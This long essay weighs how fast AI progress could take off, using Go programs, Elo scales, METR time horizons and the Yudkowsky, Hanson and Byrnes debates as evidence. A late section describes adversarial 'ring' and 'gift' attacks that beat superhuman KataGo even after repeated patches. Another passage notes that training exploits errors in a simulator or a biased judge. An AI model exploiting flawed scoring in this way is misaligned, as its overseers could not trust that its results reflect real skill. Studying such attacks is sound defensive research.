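The size of the lead depends on the trend one starts from. Christiano took one stone to be worth 230 Elo points, so a trend of one stone a year would be 230 points a year, and the lead before any deductions would be nine years instead of eleven. Older games suggest a slower trend. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* gathers public games between people and leading programs since 1989. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave Handtalk, the leading program of the day, an 11-stone handicap, and Handtalk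 won two of the three games. This puts it at about 6 kyu. (Kyu grades count down from 30 for a beginner to 1, after which dan grades count up.) Programs took about 15 years to climb the nine or ten grades from there to 4 or 5 dan, which is around 150 Elo points a year. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero would be about 16 years ahead before deductions.

A trend based on the years just before AlphaGo would probably be steeper. From about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info, Go programs gained little from faster processors because they could not use the extra power. In 2006 programmers adopted UCT, a tree search related to AlphaGo Zero's, and more hardware helped again. The games are also hard to compare because they were played on very different hardware. One event in November 2014 used two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui less than a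 year later. Ten years is a reasonable guess in the middle of a wide range.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress, arguing that someone looking back over the record can try one measure after another until the progress looks predictable. He thought the climb from 5-dan amateur to the top professional rank in four years was a huge leap, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 had really been 5 dan under normal conditions. He was also amazed by the claim that the last version was eight stones stronger than AlphaGo, since he would not have been shocked if even a perfect player could not give Lee Sedol nine. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed amount of Elo, following DeepMind's conversion, and that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014. The date is a good answer to the charge of hindsight, because nobody could have fitted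 a 2014 graph to AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the explanation of the unit, and the estimate in Elo proved less favourable to Christiano.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that nearly every component of AlphaGo existed before it, yet the earlier steps had not brought steady gains in Go-playing strength. A design with 95 per cent of the technology may have much less than 95 per cent of the performance. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, did not fly 80 per cent as well as their aeroplane. So a slightly less advanced AI may exist six months before the decisive one and still be of little use.

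His colleague Nate Soares argued that DeepMind had taken the earlier design apart and rebuilt it, and that the rebuilt system learned along a much steeper curve. He did not claim that AlphaGo Zero's skill leapt suddenly during training. He expects the main gains in early general AI to come from such new designs, not from further progress by existing systems. If so, the training curve would matter again in one case, where a new design learns in days and ends far above everything before it, which leaves people almost no time to respond. Christiano's test also covers that case, because the new system would be far better than anything trained six months earlier, but how often this happens is an open question.

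### Why Go was easy to improve

Christiano thinks the jump happened because hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did. He expects a field to improve quickly when people first invest in it and more slowly after years of heavy spending, and he expects companies to spend enormous sums on every technology close to general AI.

The record for Go partly supports him. computer-go.info attributes the early programs to a few amateurs and dates large corporate spending to early 2016, or somewhat earlier in private. But the small field had been growing since about 1990, as more programmers worked on Go full time and teams replaced individuals. Go programmers also began to consider deep convolutional networks, the kind of neural network that AlphaGo used, only in late 2014. The change of method and the increase in spending came within about a year of each other, so their effects cannot be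 separated using the ratings.

Yudkowsky accepted the facts about spending but not the forecast. Companies were already investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, he pointed out, but no other medium-sized team with a corporation's chips was building that kind of Go player. Similarly, the world could spend a trillion dollars on AI and still neglect the approach that turns out to matter. The forecast therefore depends on how broadly one defines the field. Christiano defines it broadly because he thinks general AI will use the methods companies already use for everything else.

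He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. A jump of that size could speed up progress across AI, as DeepMind's arrival did in Go, even if AI had not been a neglected field beforehand.

### What 3,200 Elo points mean

Both men talked about rates of progress in Elo, and the scale itself affects how such rates look. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the underlying model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. For two players whose ratings differ by d points,

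odds = 10^(d/400)

Every 400 rating points multiplies the odds by ten, so a gap of 3,200 points implies odds of 100 million to one. Nobody has run enough games against the programs of 2012 to test those odds directly. The figure comes from a chain of comparisons in which each program plays others fairly close to its own level, and errors in those comparisons can add up.

A steady gain of 200 Elo points a year is linear on this scale, but it multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 3.2 every year, which is exponential growth. Ord objects to the common remark that chess programs, unlike AI in other fields, have improved only linearly, because the same record would justify calling their progress exponential. He knows of no agreed way to decide which scale is the natural one for intelligence, or whether a natural scale exists.

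The words "steady" and "explosive" therefore mean little without a scale. Someone can make a fast take-off look likely by plotting the odds, which rise sharply even in the quiet years before AlphaGo, or make it look less likely by plotting Elo.

The year a program first beat the world's best player is the same whatever units one uses to measure skill. Christiano's estimate in years is also less sensitive to the choice of scale than a bare growth rate, because it compares the new program with past progress. If one changes the scale for both, the program's lead over the trend stays the same. But the estimate still depends on which curve one extends. A straight line through the odds in 2011 and 2012, instead of through the ratings, would take about 146 million years to reach AlphaGo Zero. Nobody would choose that line, since earlier progress in Go did not follow it, but the choice can be much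 less obvious when the record is short or noisy.

### Crossing the human range

Another measure of development time is how long programs took to go from human beginner to human champion level. In chess it took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In Go it took more than 30 years, from some point before 1987 to 2017, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Short summaries by AI Impacts (2020) give over 30 years for English draughts and about 20 for StarCraft, where the end point was high professional rather than superhuman play.

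| Game | Development time, beginner to top level | One training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | AlphaZero passed the champion program in 4 hours |
| Go | More than 30 years | AlphaGo Zero passed the 2016 AlphaGo in 36 hours |
| StarCraft | About 20 years | AlphaStar trained for 44 days after learning from human games |

In Go, development took several thousand times as long as the three-day training run. This is the clearest evidence against inferring P2 from the length of that run.

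These figures start with people who have barely learned the rules, so they combine differences in talent with differences in practice. That makes them poor grounds for expecting general AI to spend 30 years in the human range. Programs crossed the narrower range from serious player to champion much faster. In Go, they went from strong amateur play in 2012 to superhuman play in 2017. For chess, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the best program of 1984 at 1,631 Elo and has programs passing human level by 2005. If human level means 2,882, the highest rating any person has reached, programs gained about 60 points a year. At that rate, they would take about 11 years to go from a master's 2,200 to the human record.

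The long times also partly reflect the slow computers and small budgets of the era. In image recognition, a more recent task, AI Impacts found that programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That is still much longer than the months that define a fast take-off, but it is close to the two years that Yudkowsky cited for Go, and both cases involve neural networks on modern hardware.

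### How often technology jumps

Christiano believes that, in technology generally, a slightly worse version usually comes first. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, tested a similar claim on 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. She measured each jump by how many years the previous trend would have taken to make the same progress. She found ten events that were clearly jumps of more than a hundred years, and another five that were clearly jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

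By this standard, AlphaGo Zero's ten-year lead over the old trend is on the border of the smaller class. DeepMind built up that lead in several steps. The largest step between two of its own programs, from the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo to AlphaGo Master, added between five and six years of progress at the old rate. AlphaGo Zero itself added 327 points, or about 1.6 years.

A typical trend had a large jump only about once per thousand years, but such jumps made up about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends that Grace studied. The share of progress is more relevant to take-off, which concerns a whole stretch of progress rather than an average year. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because Grace and her colleagues looked for trends in which people suspected a jump.

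The pattern of jumps gives Christiano some support. Features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend when the less certain cases are included, while all other measures had 0.7. Progress was also smoother on a product's main function than on its secondary features. This is roughly what one would expect if people make steady progress on what they care about most, although Grace leaves open whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

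The history of flight fits Yudkowsky's view better. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight took about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly the whole distance without stopping. General AI could become much more useful just as suddenly if its usefulness depends on some threshold, such as being able to finish a long project without help. Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as the best counterexample to his view. Over the previous thousand years, explosives had only gone from about half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice it, and nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. He thinks special reasons made that jump likely, including the large minimum amount of material that a chain reaction needs.

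The choice of curve matters here too. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if the earlier growth of ships is extended as a line or an exponential. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending that curve instead reduces the lead to 11 to 13 years.

Only two of the trends concerned AI, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out, and AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead in image recognition. The wider data also suggest that progress may not settle down after a jump. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a jump. Progress in Go was also faster for two years after AlphaGo defeated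 Fan Hui.

### The six-month test for general models

Applying Christiano's test to general AI requires a score for models that do many different things. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its first report on this measure, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 every six months, so if the best model could handle one-hour tasks, the best model six months later could handle tasks of about an hour and 50 minutes. In 2026, Ord described the growth of recent years as exponential, or perhaps faster.

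Christiano's view predicts growth at a constant factor, with each model somewhat better than the last and no sudden break. Such growth is not slow, since ten doublings would take less than six years and turn one hour into about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. A fast take-off would show up as a sharp rise in the six-month growth factor, and growth faster than exponential would be a mild form of that.

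However, the time horizon may not show such a rise. METR's current tasks take humans at most 16 hours, and METR has warned that they can't be used to estimate longer horizons. A model with a one-hour horizon is four doublings away from that limit. Beyond the limit, a model slightly better than its predecessor could get much the same result as one that is vastly better.

Measuring progress by time horizon is also a choice, as it is with Elo. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which grows without limit as the machine approaches perfect reliability. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in every hour of work. Its chance of getting through a given hour without failing is 95.8 per cent with a 16-hour horizon, 99.6 per cent with a 160-hour horizon and 99.96 per cent with a 1,600-hour horizon. The horizon has grown a hundredfold while hourly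 reliability has gained about four percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the work. Someone who checks the model every hour would hardly notice the improvement, though it would matter to a company that wants to leave the model unattended for a month.

Even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. The model could still be worse than people at learning on the job or from few examples. Indexes that combine many benchmarks into one score, such as the research group Epoch AI's, cover a wider range of tasks, but Ord notes that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem of scale. A gain of ten points in six months could be an acceleration on one reasonable scale and a slowdown on another. An index is most useful for Christiano's test when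 it compares one six-month period with the periods before it, using the same tasks and scale, and when the best models still fail enough tasks to leave room for improvement.

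## What one simple method says about general intelligence

Progress in general AI could stay steady for years and then speed up sharply if one discovery supplied most of what current systems lack. Such a discovery is possible only if general intelligence rests on a few simple methods (P3). In October 2017, the month DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about what it implied for P3.

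### The exchange of October 2017

Yudkowsky's first point was that AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge, yet outplayed the versions that had studied human games. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge of this kind would keep an AI from improving quickly in many fields at once. He now felt able to repeat his old line: "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap."

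Yudkowsky also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, while the first AlphaGo had used two. Hanson had expected that fitting AI to a new field would take many components, which specialised companies would build and sell to one another, so that no laboratory could get far ahead of the rest. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero without such a market. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build the program, the reason was Google's special chips or DeepMind's skill at using published ideas. Go programs had also risen over two years without any AI improving its own design.

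These points are not equally strong. The program did learn without human games. But DeepMind's lead was short, since outside groups soon built their own versions. The program also owed much of its strength to a tree search that people had designed, not just to its network. Wu later made gains in efficiency with KataGo by combining many moderate changes, some of them specific to Go, much as Hanson would have expected.

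Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple tools with superhuman abilities. A sorting program can put a million names in order faster than any clerk. Linear regression, which fits a line to data, predicts many things better than people do and needs little more than a few standard operations on tables of numbers. Such tools had accumulated for decades without producing anything close to general AI. He considered AlphaGo Zero a good new tool of this kind and expected more like it. But programmers solve most problems by combining many simple tools, and the combinations get so complicated that managing them becomes the main difficulty. In such systems, he thought, the basic design matters much less than the many details.

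Hanson rejected the view that, once people have enough good tools, a few obvious combinations might do nearly every job in the economy, and the team that finds the last tool might overtake the rest of the world. He granted that neither this view nor his own was easy to prove wrong. He thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems that are both capable and broad. The human brain is arguably one, and broad AI systems would be others once they existed.

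In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson framed the disagreement as one about the size of the pieces that make up intelligence. If there are ten, each must be big, and finding one could bring a large jump. If there are 100,000, almost every discovery will be small. He argued that in industry, schooling and academic research, most of the value comes from many specific tools and little from the most general ones, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He accepted that AlphaGo was a large advance, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. Part of his evidence was that citations are spread across papers in much the same way in every field, even mathematics, where people like to think that a few powerful ideas matter most. This is weak support, because citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which may differ greatly from its effect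 on what machines can do.

### How far one result should move opinion

A result favours one view over another only if it was more likely on that view. Call the two views "few methods" and "many parts". Bayes' rule then gives the new odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(result | few methods) / P(result | many parts)

Suppose someone at the start of 2017 thinks the two views equally likely. This person gives a 60 per cent chance that a program like AlphaGo Zero will appear within a few years if the few-methods view is right, and a 40 per cent chance if the many-parts view is right, because on Hanson's account simple tools can master single tasks. The program is 1.5 times as likely on the few-methods view, so its appearance raises belief in that view from 50 to 60 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely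 the program is on one view than on the other.

| Chance of the result if few methods | Chance if many parts | Ratio | Belief that starts at 50% | Belief that starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| 6% | 4% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about the second column. If Hanson's theory implied that nobody could master Go without centuries of human knowledge, then AlphaGo Zero was strong evidence against it, as in the second row. Hanson said his claim had always been about broad competence, which puts him nearer the first row. His 2008 posts are slight evidence against him, since he wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights, and a Go program is a tool. A ratio of about two seems fair, which would move an undecided reader from 50 to 67 per cent and a sceptic from 20 to 33 per cent.

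The third row shows that surprise alone is weak evidence. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. That may be so, but a result that surprises both sides supports one of them only to the extent that it surprised the other more.

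Hanson added that periods without breakthroughs are also evidence. A big terrorist attack is weak evidence that attacks are getting worse, but each day without one is weak evidence against this, and over the whole record the two may cancel out. Suppose that a breakthrough the size of AlphaGo Zero has a 20 per cent chance in any year on the few-methods view and 15 per cent on the many-parts view. A year with a breakthrough then multiplies the odds of the few-methods view against the many-parts view by 1.33, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.94. One breakthrough and five years without one multiply the odds by 0.98, leaving them almost unchanged.

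One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was more like the third or fourth case than the first, because neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games. Three breakthroughs in six years would roughly double the odds in the same example. Doubling them somewhat overstates the effect, because the breakthroughs shared a method and a cause, cheaper computing power, so they were not independent.

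### Where the complexity goes

The best objection to Hanson's reply was that AlphaGo Zero improved on earlier programs by being simpler. Chess and Go programs had relied on elaborate combinations of hand-made parts, and AlphaGo Zero dropped most of those parts. If progress mainly consists of adding detail, such improvements should be rare.

Another participant, who leaned towards Hanson, saw two ways to explain it. New methods might keep absorbing what people used to build by hand, so that AI becomes broader without becoming more complicated. Alternatively, neural networks might have only just become practical, with researchers trying the simplest uses first and the complications still to come. A single game could not show which explanation was right. That would require watching over many years whether the broadest systems get simpler.

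People also questioned the evidence from the brain, because the complexity of the one general intelligence that evolution has produced shows how much is enough, and the minimum could be far lower. Others argued that nobody evolved a separate module for chemistry or engineering, so these abilities must all come from a common source and will arrive in AI together. But breadth of ability does not by itself show that there are few parts. A brain with hundreds of specialised parts could design cars by using them in new combinations, just as a person can build a wardrobe with saws and drills that are useful for many jobs.

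The comparison with other apes has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky thinks human brains mattered a great deal because they had a better architecture than those of chimpanzees. Hanson told AI Impacts that modest improvements in watching, imitating and speaking took our ancestors past a threshold, after which knowledge could build up from one generation to the next. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* in support. By his summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most IQ-type tests and beat them only at learning from others. This favours content over architecture, though a human brain is far from mature at three. It offers limited reassurance about take-off, because on Hanson's own account a few small changes to the brain eventually had enormous effects.

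Much of the argument also depends on how one measures complexity. Program length alone is a crude measure, because a short program that learns from a huge collection of data may owe most of its ability to the data. Almost any learning system would look simple by that measure. Language models are simple only if their training data is left out, while AlphaGo Zero is simple even with its data included, because it generated that data from the rules of Go.

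### The evidence from language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all leading ones use the transformer, a general-purpose network design from 2017. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it applied to GPT-3 and its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-2, a standard design with a lot of computing power, had beaten many specialised programs without extra training for their tasks, and a year later GPT-3 was much better just because it was bigger. Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, since specialised systems still beat GPT-3 at many tasks. In 2021, he judged that it had been one or two years ahead of everyone else.

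These models are better evidence about P3 than AlphaGo Zero was, because they are broad. The same network can translate, write programs and answer questions about law, and nobody built a separate part for each. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even he had argued it should be. 1a3orn looked for a clear prediction of this in the old debate and found none. Yudkowsky had predicted that human-level AI would take only a few insights, perhaps about ten, but 1a3orn sides with Hanson on that question, citing a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things.

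Hanson's view also fits how developers make these models. They train them on a large share of everything humans have written, and carefully choose how much of it should be program code, scientific papers or text in other languages. 1a3orn notes that the paper on PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, credits 18 people for data, more than for architecture. Since then, developers have added many separately built training environments, each with its own tasks and automatic checks. A company that has to build hundreds of these is adding competence one piece at a time, which is close to what Hanson described.

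But in 2008 Hanson thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand as logical statements, and 1a3orn counts this as his clearest mistake. Language models took in far more knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone having to rewrite it. Broad AI did need human knowledge, as Hanson said, but getting it was much less of an obstacle than he expected, because a model can absorb centuries of writing in a single training run. The separately built environments are more likely to slow progress, since people or AI systems have to make each one.

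The two men also disagreed about hardware. By 1a3orn's account, Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson expected advanced AI to need vast content and vast computing power. Developments since 2012 have favored Hanson's view, as researchers have repeatedly gotten better results by running known methods on much more hardware. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* attributes even AlphaZero's success to scale and computation. On that reading, the Go programs show that simple methods beat human expertise when computing power is plentiful, but they give little reason to think a cleverer architecture could have done without that computing power.

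Studies of efficiency can help show whether progress came from a few big ideas or many small ones. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small training runs to see how much each had helped. Together, the innovations explained less than a factor of ten. According to their summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the total came from a few innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

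This supports Yudkowsky on the number of ideas that matter and Hanson on how suddenly they produce gains. If an idea saves half the computing power in a small run and 99 per cent in an enormous one, whoever finds it gains little at first and has to build larger and larger computers to get the rest. Some of the measured progress may not come from algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because better training data can produce the same savings.

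So P3 holds up better for the basic design of AI than it did in 2017, but the argument for a fast take-off also depends on a large jump in ability soon after someone finds the last missing idea. The transformer was a simple idea with enormous consequences, but they took years to arrive.

### An undiscovered core of intelligence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system, with about 100 million repeating units, that starts out untrained. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

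Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all of their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to a useful level but gives them no clear way to improve beyond it. A system that learned as the brain does would have to build its understanding from scratch. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and very little more to make strongly superhuman. He argues that anything that could stop such a system at human level would probably have stopped it earlier, before it could do any useful intellectual work that language models cannot.

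From this comparison, Byrnes estimates that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions. The transition would last between zero and two years and might happen within a single training run. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train and run a human-level system. None of this requires AI to improve itself, so Byrnes is defending the direct version of the argument, as Yudkowsky did in 2017.

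Byrnes thinks the core of intelligence may be hard to find, which would explain why nobody has discovered so valuable a method yet. In 2025 he compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and noted that a proof can be elegant and still take people a very long time to find. He also expects language models to remain research aids, comparable to a software library or a search engine, and to contribute little more than that to finding the new method.

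Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the simple core of language models, yet they took many years of research. He expects weaker versions of any new method to come first, running on huge clusters of computers and probably combined with language models. He also expects that somebody would use a much less efficient version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single graphics card.

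Greenblatt also compared general AI with Go. He assumed that a skilled player is two standard deviations above the average player and that a strongly superhuman program is about seven and a half above. From AlphaGo Zero's results, he estimated that a program improves by two to four standard deviations with ten times as much computing power, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take something like 30 to 300 times as much. For general AI near the level of the best humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power, which no laboratory could add in a few weeks.

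Asked by Byrnes what could hold the new method back after its first successes, Greenblatt answers that early versions might be inefficient, needing perhaps a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn the same things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which Byrnes revised in February 2026, collects estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that pace, closing a thousandfold gap would take five to seven years. Byrnes does not accept that the pace would apply to the new method. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argues that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their reliance on data and computing power, a reliance that a brain-like system would not share.

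Another critic, replying to Byrnes, pointed out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain depends on 20 innovations, engineers who had found only some of them should already have a working AI, perhaps one that is only as capable as an unskilled person or is very expensive to run. A third participant answered that engineers may not find the pieces in the order evolution did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place, even though the engine's inventors had a working machine at every stage.

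In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts that general AI may need a new method but doubts that this would change the pace of progress. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so by this rule an equally important idea should take about nine more, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within three. He writes that new methods have in the past become useful when old ones stopped improving with scale, and that progress then continued at much the same rate.

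Part of Alexander's own reasoning, however, suggests a faster take-off. He notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger systems, and that those systems now exist. A laboratory could therefore give a new method enormous computing power almost at once, removing one of the delays that made the transformer's effects gradual.

Years of steady progress in language models is weak evidence about whether Byrnes is right, because he expects the new method to look irrelevant until it is nearly finished. But he also predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, whatever further training they receive. That prediction could fail sooner, and if it does, AI will have reached that breadth of ability without the core he describes.

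## What makes a domain closed

Even if a few simple methods can produce skill in every field, they only work where there is something suitable to train on. According to P4, the tasks that matter either allow the same kind of practice as games or benefit from skill learned in game-like tasks. Few tasks are entirely game-like or entirely unlike games, because a closed domain has several separate features and a task can have some without the others.

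### Six conditions

Self-play in Go depends on six features of the game:

- People know all the rules.
- A simulator computes exactly what follows from each move.
- Trials are cheap and fast.
- The score is certain.
- The set of possible moves is finite, and small enough to search.
- The opponent gets stronger as the learner does.

Nobody can write a simulator without knowing the domain's rules. A program may try to infer the rules from records of past events, but the records cover only situations people have been in, and the program soon reaches others as it practices.

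Known rules do not guarantee an exact simulator. Physicists know the equations for moving air, but computers can solve them only approximately, and small errors build up over many steps. If each simulated step has a 99 per cent chance of matching reality, the chance of all 100 steps in a run matching is 37 per cent. Training makes the errors more harmful, because it reinforces whatever scores well in the simulator, including moves that succeed only because the simulator is wrong.

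The method still works when trials are slow or expensive, but it is no longer fast. If each game took a day and a laboratory could run 100 at once, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take 134 years.

When a score can be wrong, the effect on learning depends on whether the mistakes are random or consistent. Random mistakes only slow learning. If a judge names the wrong winner in a fraction e of games, the average difference in score between a good move and a bad one is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the number of games needed to detect it is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2e)². At a 10 per cent error rate the program needs about 1.6 times as many games, and at 40 per cent it needs 25 times as many. Consistent mistakes are worse because more games don't correct them. If the judge of an essay contest always favours long essays, the program learns to write long essays.

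The number of moves matters because the search has to try them. A network can give every move in Go a probability, but no network can list every move if a turn offers 10²⁰ of them. If the network leaves out a good move, the search never tries it, so the network never learns to include it.

An evenly matched opponent supplies exercises of the right difficulty. *TerraZero* (2026), a study of self-play for driving, calls this an automatic curriculum. When a task has no opponent, someone has to supply problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Copies of the learner may also be unsuitable practice partners for a task that involves several people with their own habits.

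### Weaknesses in a game that meets every condition

Go meets all six conditions, yet self-play has left the best Go programs with serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

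The attacker's main strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small group, and then capture the whole ring. This works because KataGo badly misjudges how safe such a ring is, not because the attacker plays Go well. The same attack works on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts can copy it without a computer's help.

A 97 per cent win rate would put the attacker about 600 Elo points above KataGo. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) call the strategy of such attackers weak and degenerate, and say that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring. A single rating can summarise a player's strength only while nobody is looking for that player's blind spots.

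KataGo's developer began fixing the weakness in December 2022. At first, 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from hand-written positions containing such rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The new networks defended well against the original attacker, but researchers then trained new attackers against them. In the table, "search" is the number of positions KataGo examined before each move. About 64 are enough for superhuman play.

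| KataGo network | Attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

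In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks on the December 2023 network to the training data, so the May network had already trained on them. It still lost more than half its games to an attack that used a ring of a slightly different shape, even with about a thousand times the search that superhuman play requires.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses in KataGo and KataGo then trained against it. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker won 81 per cent of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defence. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer and trained it to professional level, but the ring attack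 beat it too.

They suspect that self-play is the cause, since the network design has been ruled out. A program that only meets opponents that match its strength and judge positions the same way may never encounter the situations it judges badly. So the even matches that make each game informative can also hide errors that both sides share. These errors don't slow the improvement described in P1, but they limit what "superhuman" means there. KataGo is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go but much weaker against anyone who has studied its mistakes.

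### Hidden cards

Training games for poker are easy to produce because the rules are simple and a computer can deal and score millions of hands. During play, however, a program cannot see the other players' cards, so it doesn't know which position its simulator should start from.

Hidden cards also mean that a position may have no single best move. Suppose the pot holds one chip, and a player whose hand is either unbeatable or worthless may bet one more. The opponent must put in one chip to call, and wins two if the bet was a bluff. If a fraction b of the player's bets are bluffs, calling earns 2b − (1 − b), or 3b − 1, on average. The opponent therefore gains by always calling if b is above one third, and by always folding if it is below, so the player should bluff in exactly one third of bets. Whether to bet with a particular worthless hand depends on what the player does with all the other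 hands. AlphaZero's search cannot handle this, because it gives each position a value of its own and chooses moves that lead to the highest value.

Poker programs need a method that finds the right mixture of actions. One is regret matching, which *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains and uses for Diplomacy. For each action, the program keeps a running total of how much more it would have won by always taking that action than by playing as it did. It then ignores actions with negative totals and picks each of the others with a probability proportional to its total. With totals of 6, 3 and −2, it would play the first action two thirds of the time, the second one third of the time and the third never.

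In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these choices approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so it doesn't matter that the program has practised only against itself. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players, but Bakhtin and colleagues still count six-player poker among the games in which self-play was enough for superhuman strength. So hidden information required a new algorithm, but programs could still learn by self-play.

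### Too many moves and too many players

StarCraft II also hides information, since players see only the parts of the map near their own units, but the number of possible commands is a greater obstacle. A program that started with random commands would almost never find a sensible plan. AlphaStar therefore learned from people who already knew how to play, by imitating human games before it trained in its league. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human games, but it too depended on people who knew the game because, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, it relied on rewards that experts had carefully designed to guide it.

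Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, has even more possible moves per turn. Seven players secretly write orders for all their units, and then everyone's orders take effect simultaneously. A player with 17 units has about 26 valid orders for each, so there are around 10²⁴ combinations. In one position from Bakhtin and colleagues, exactly two combinations would save Austria from a strong French attack, and a random guess has about one chance in a million of finding either.

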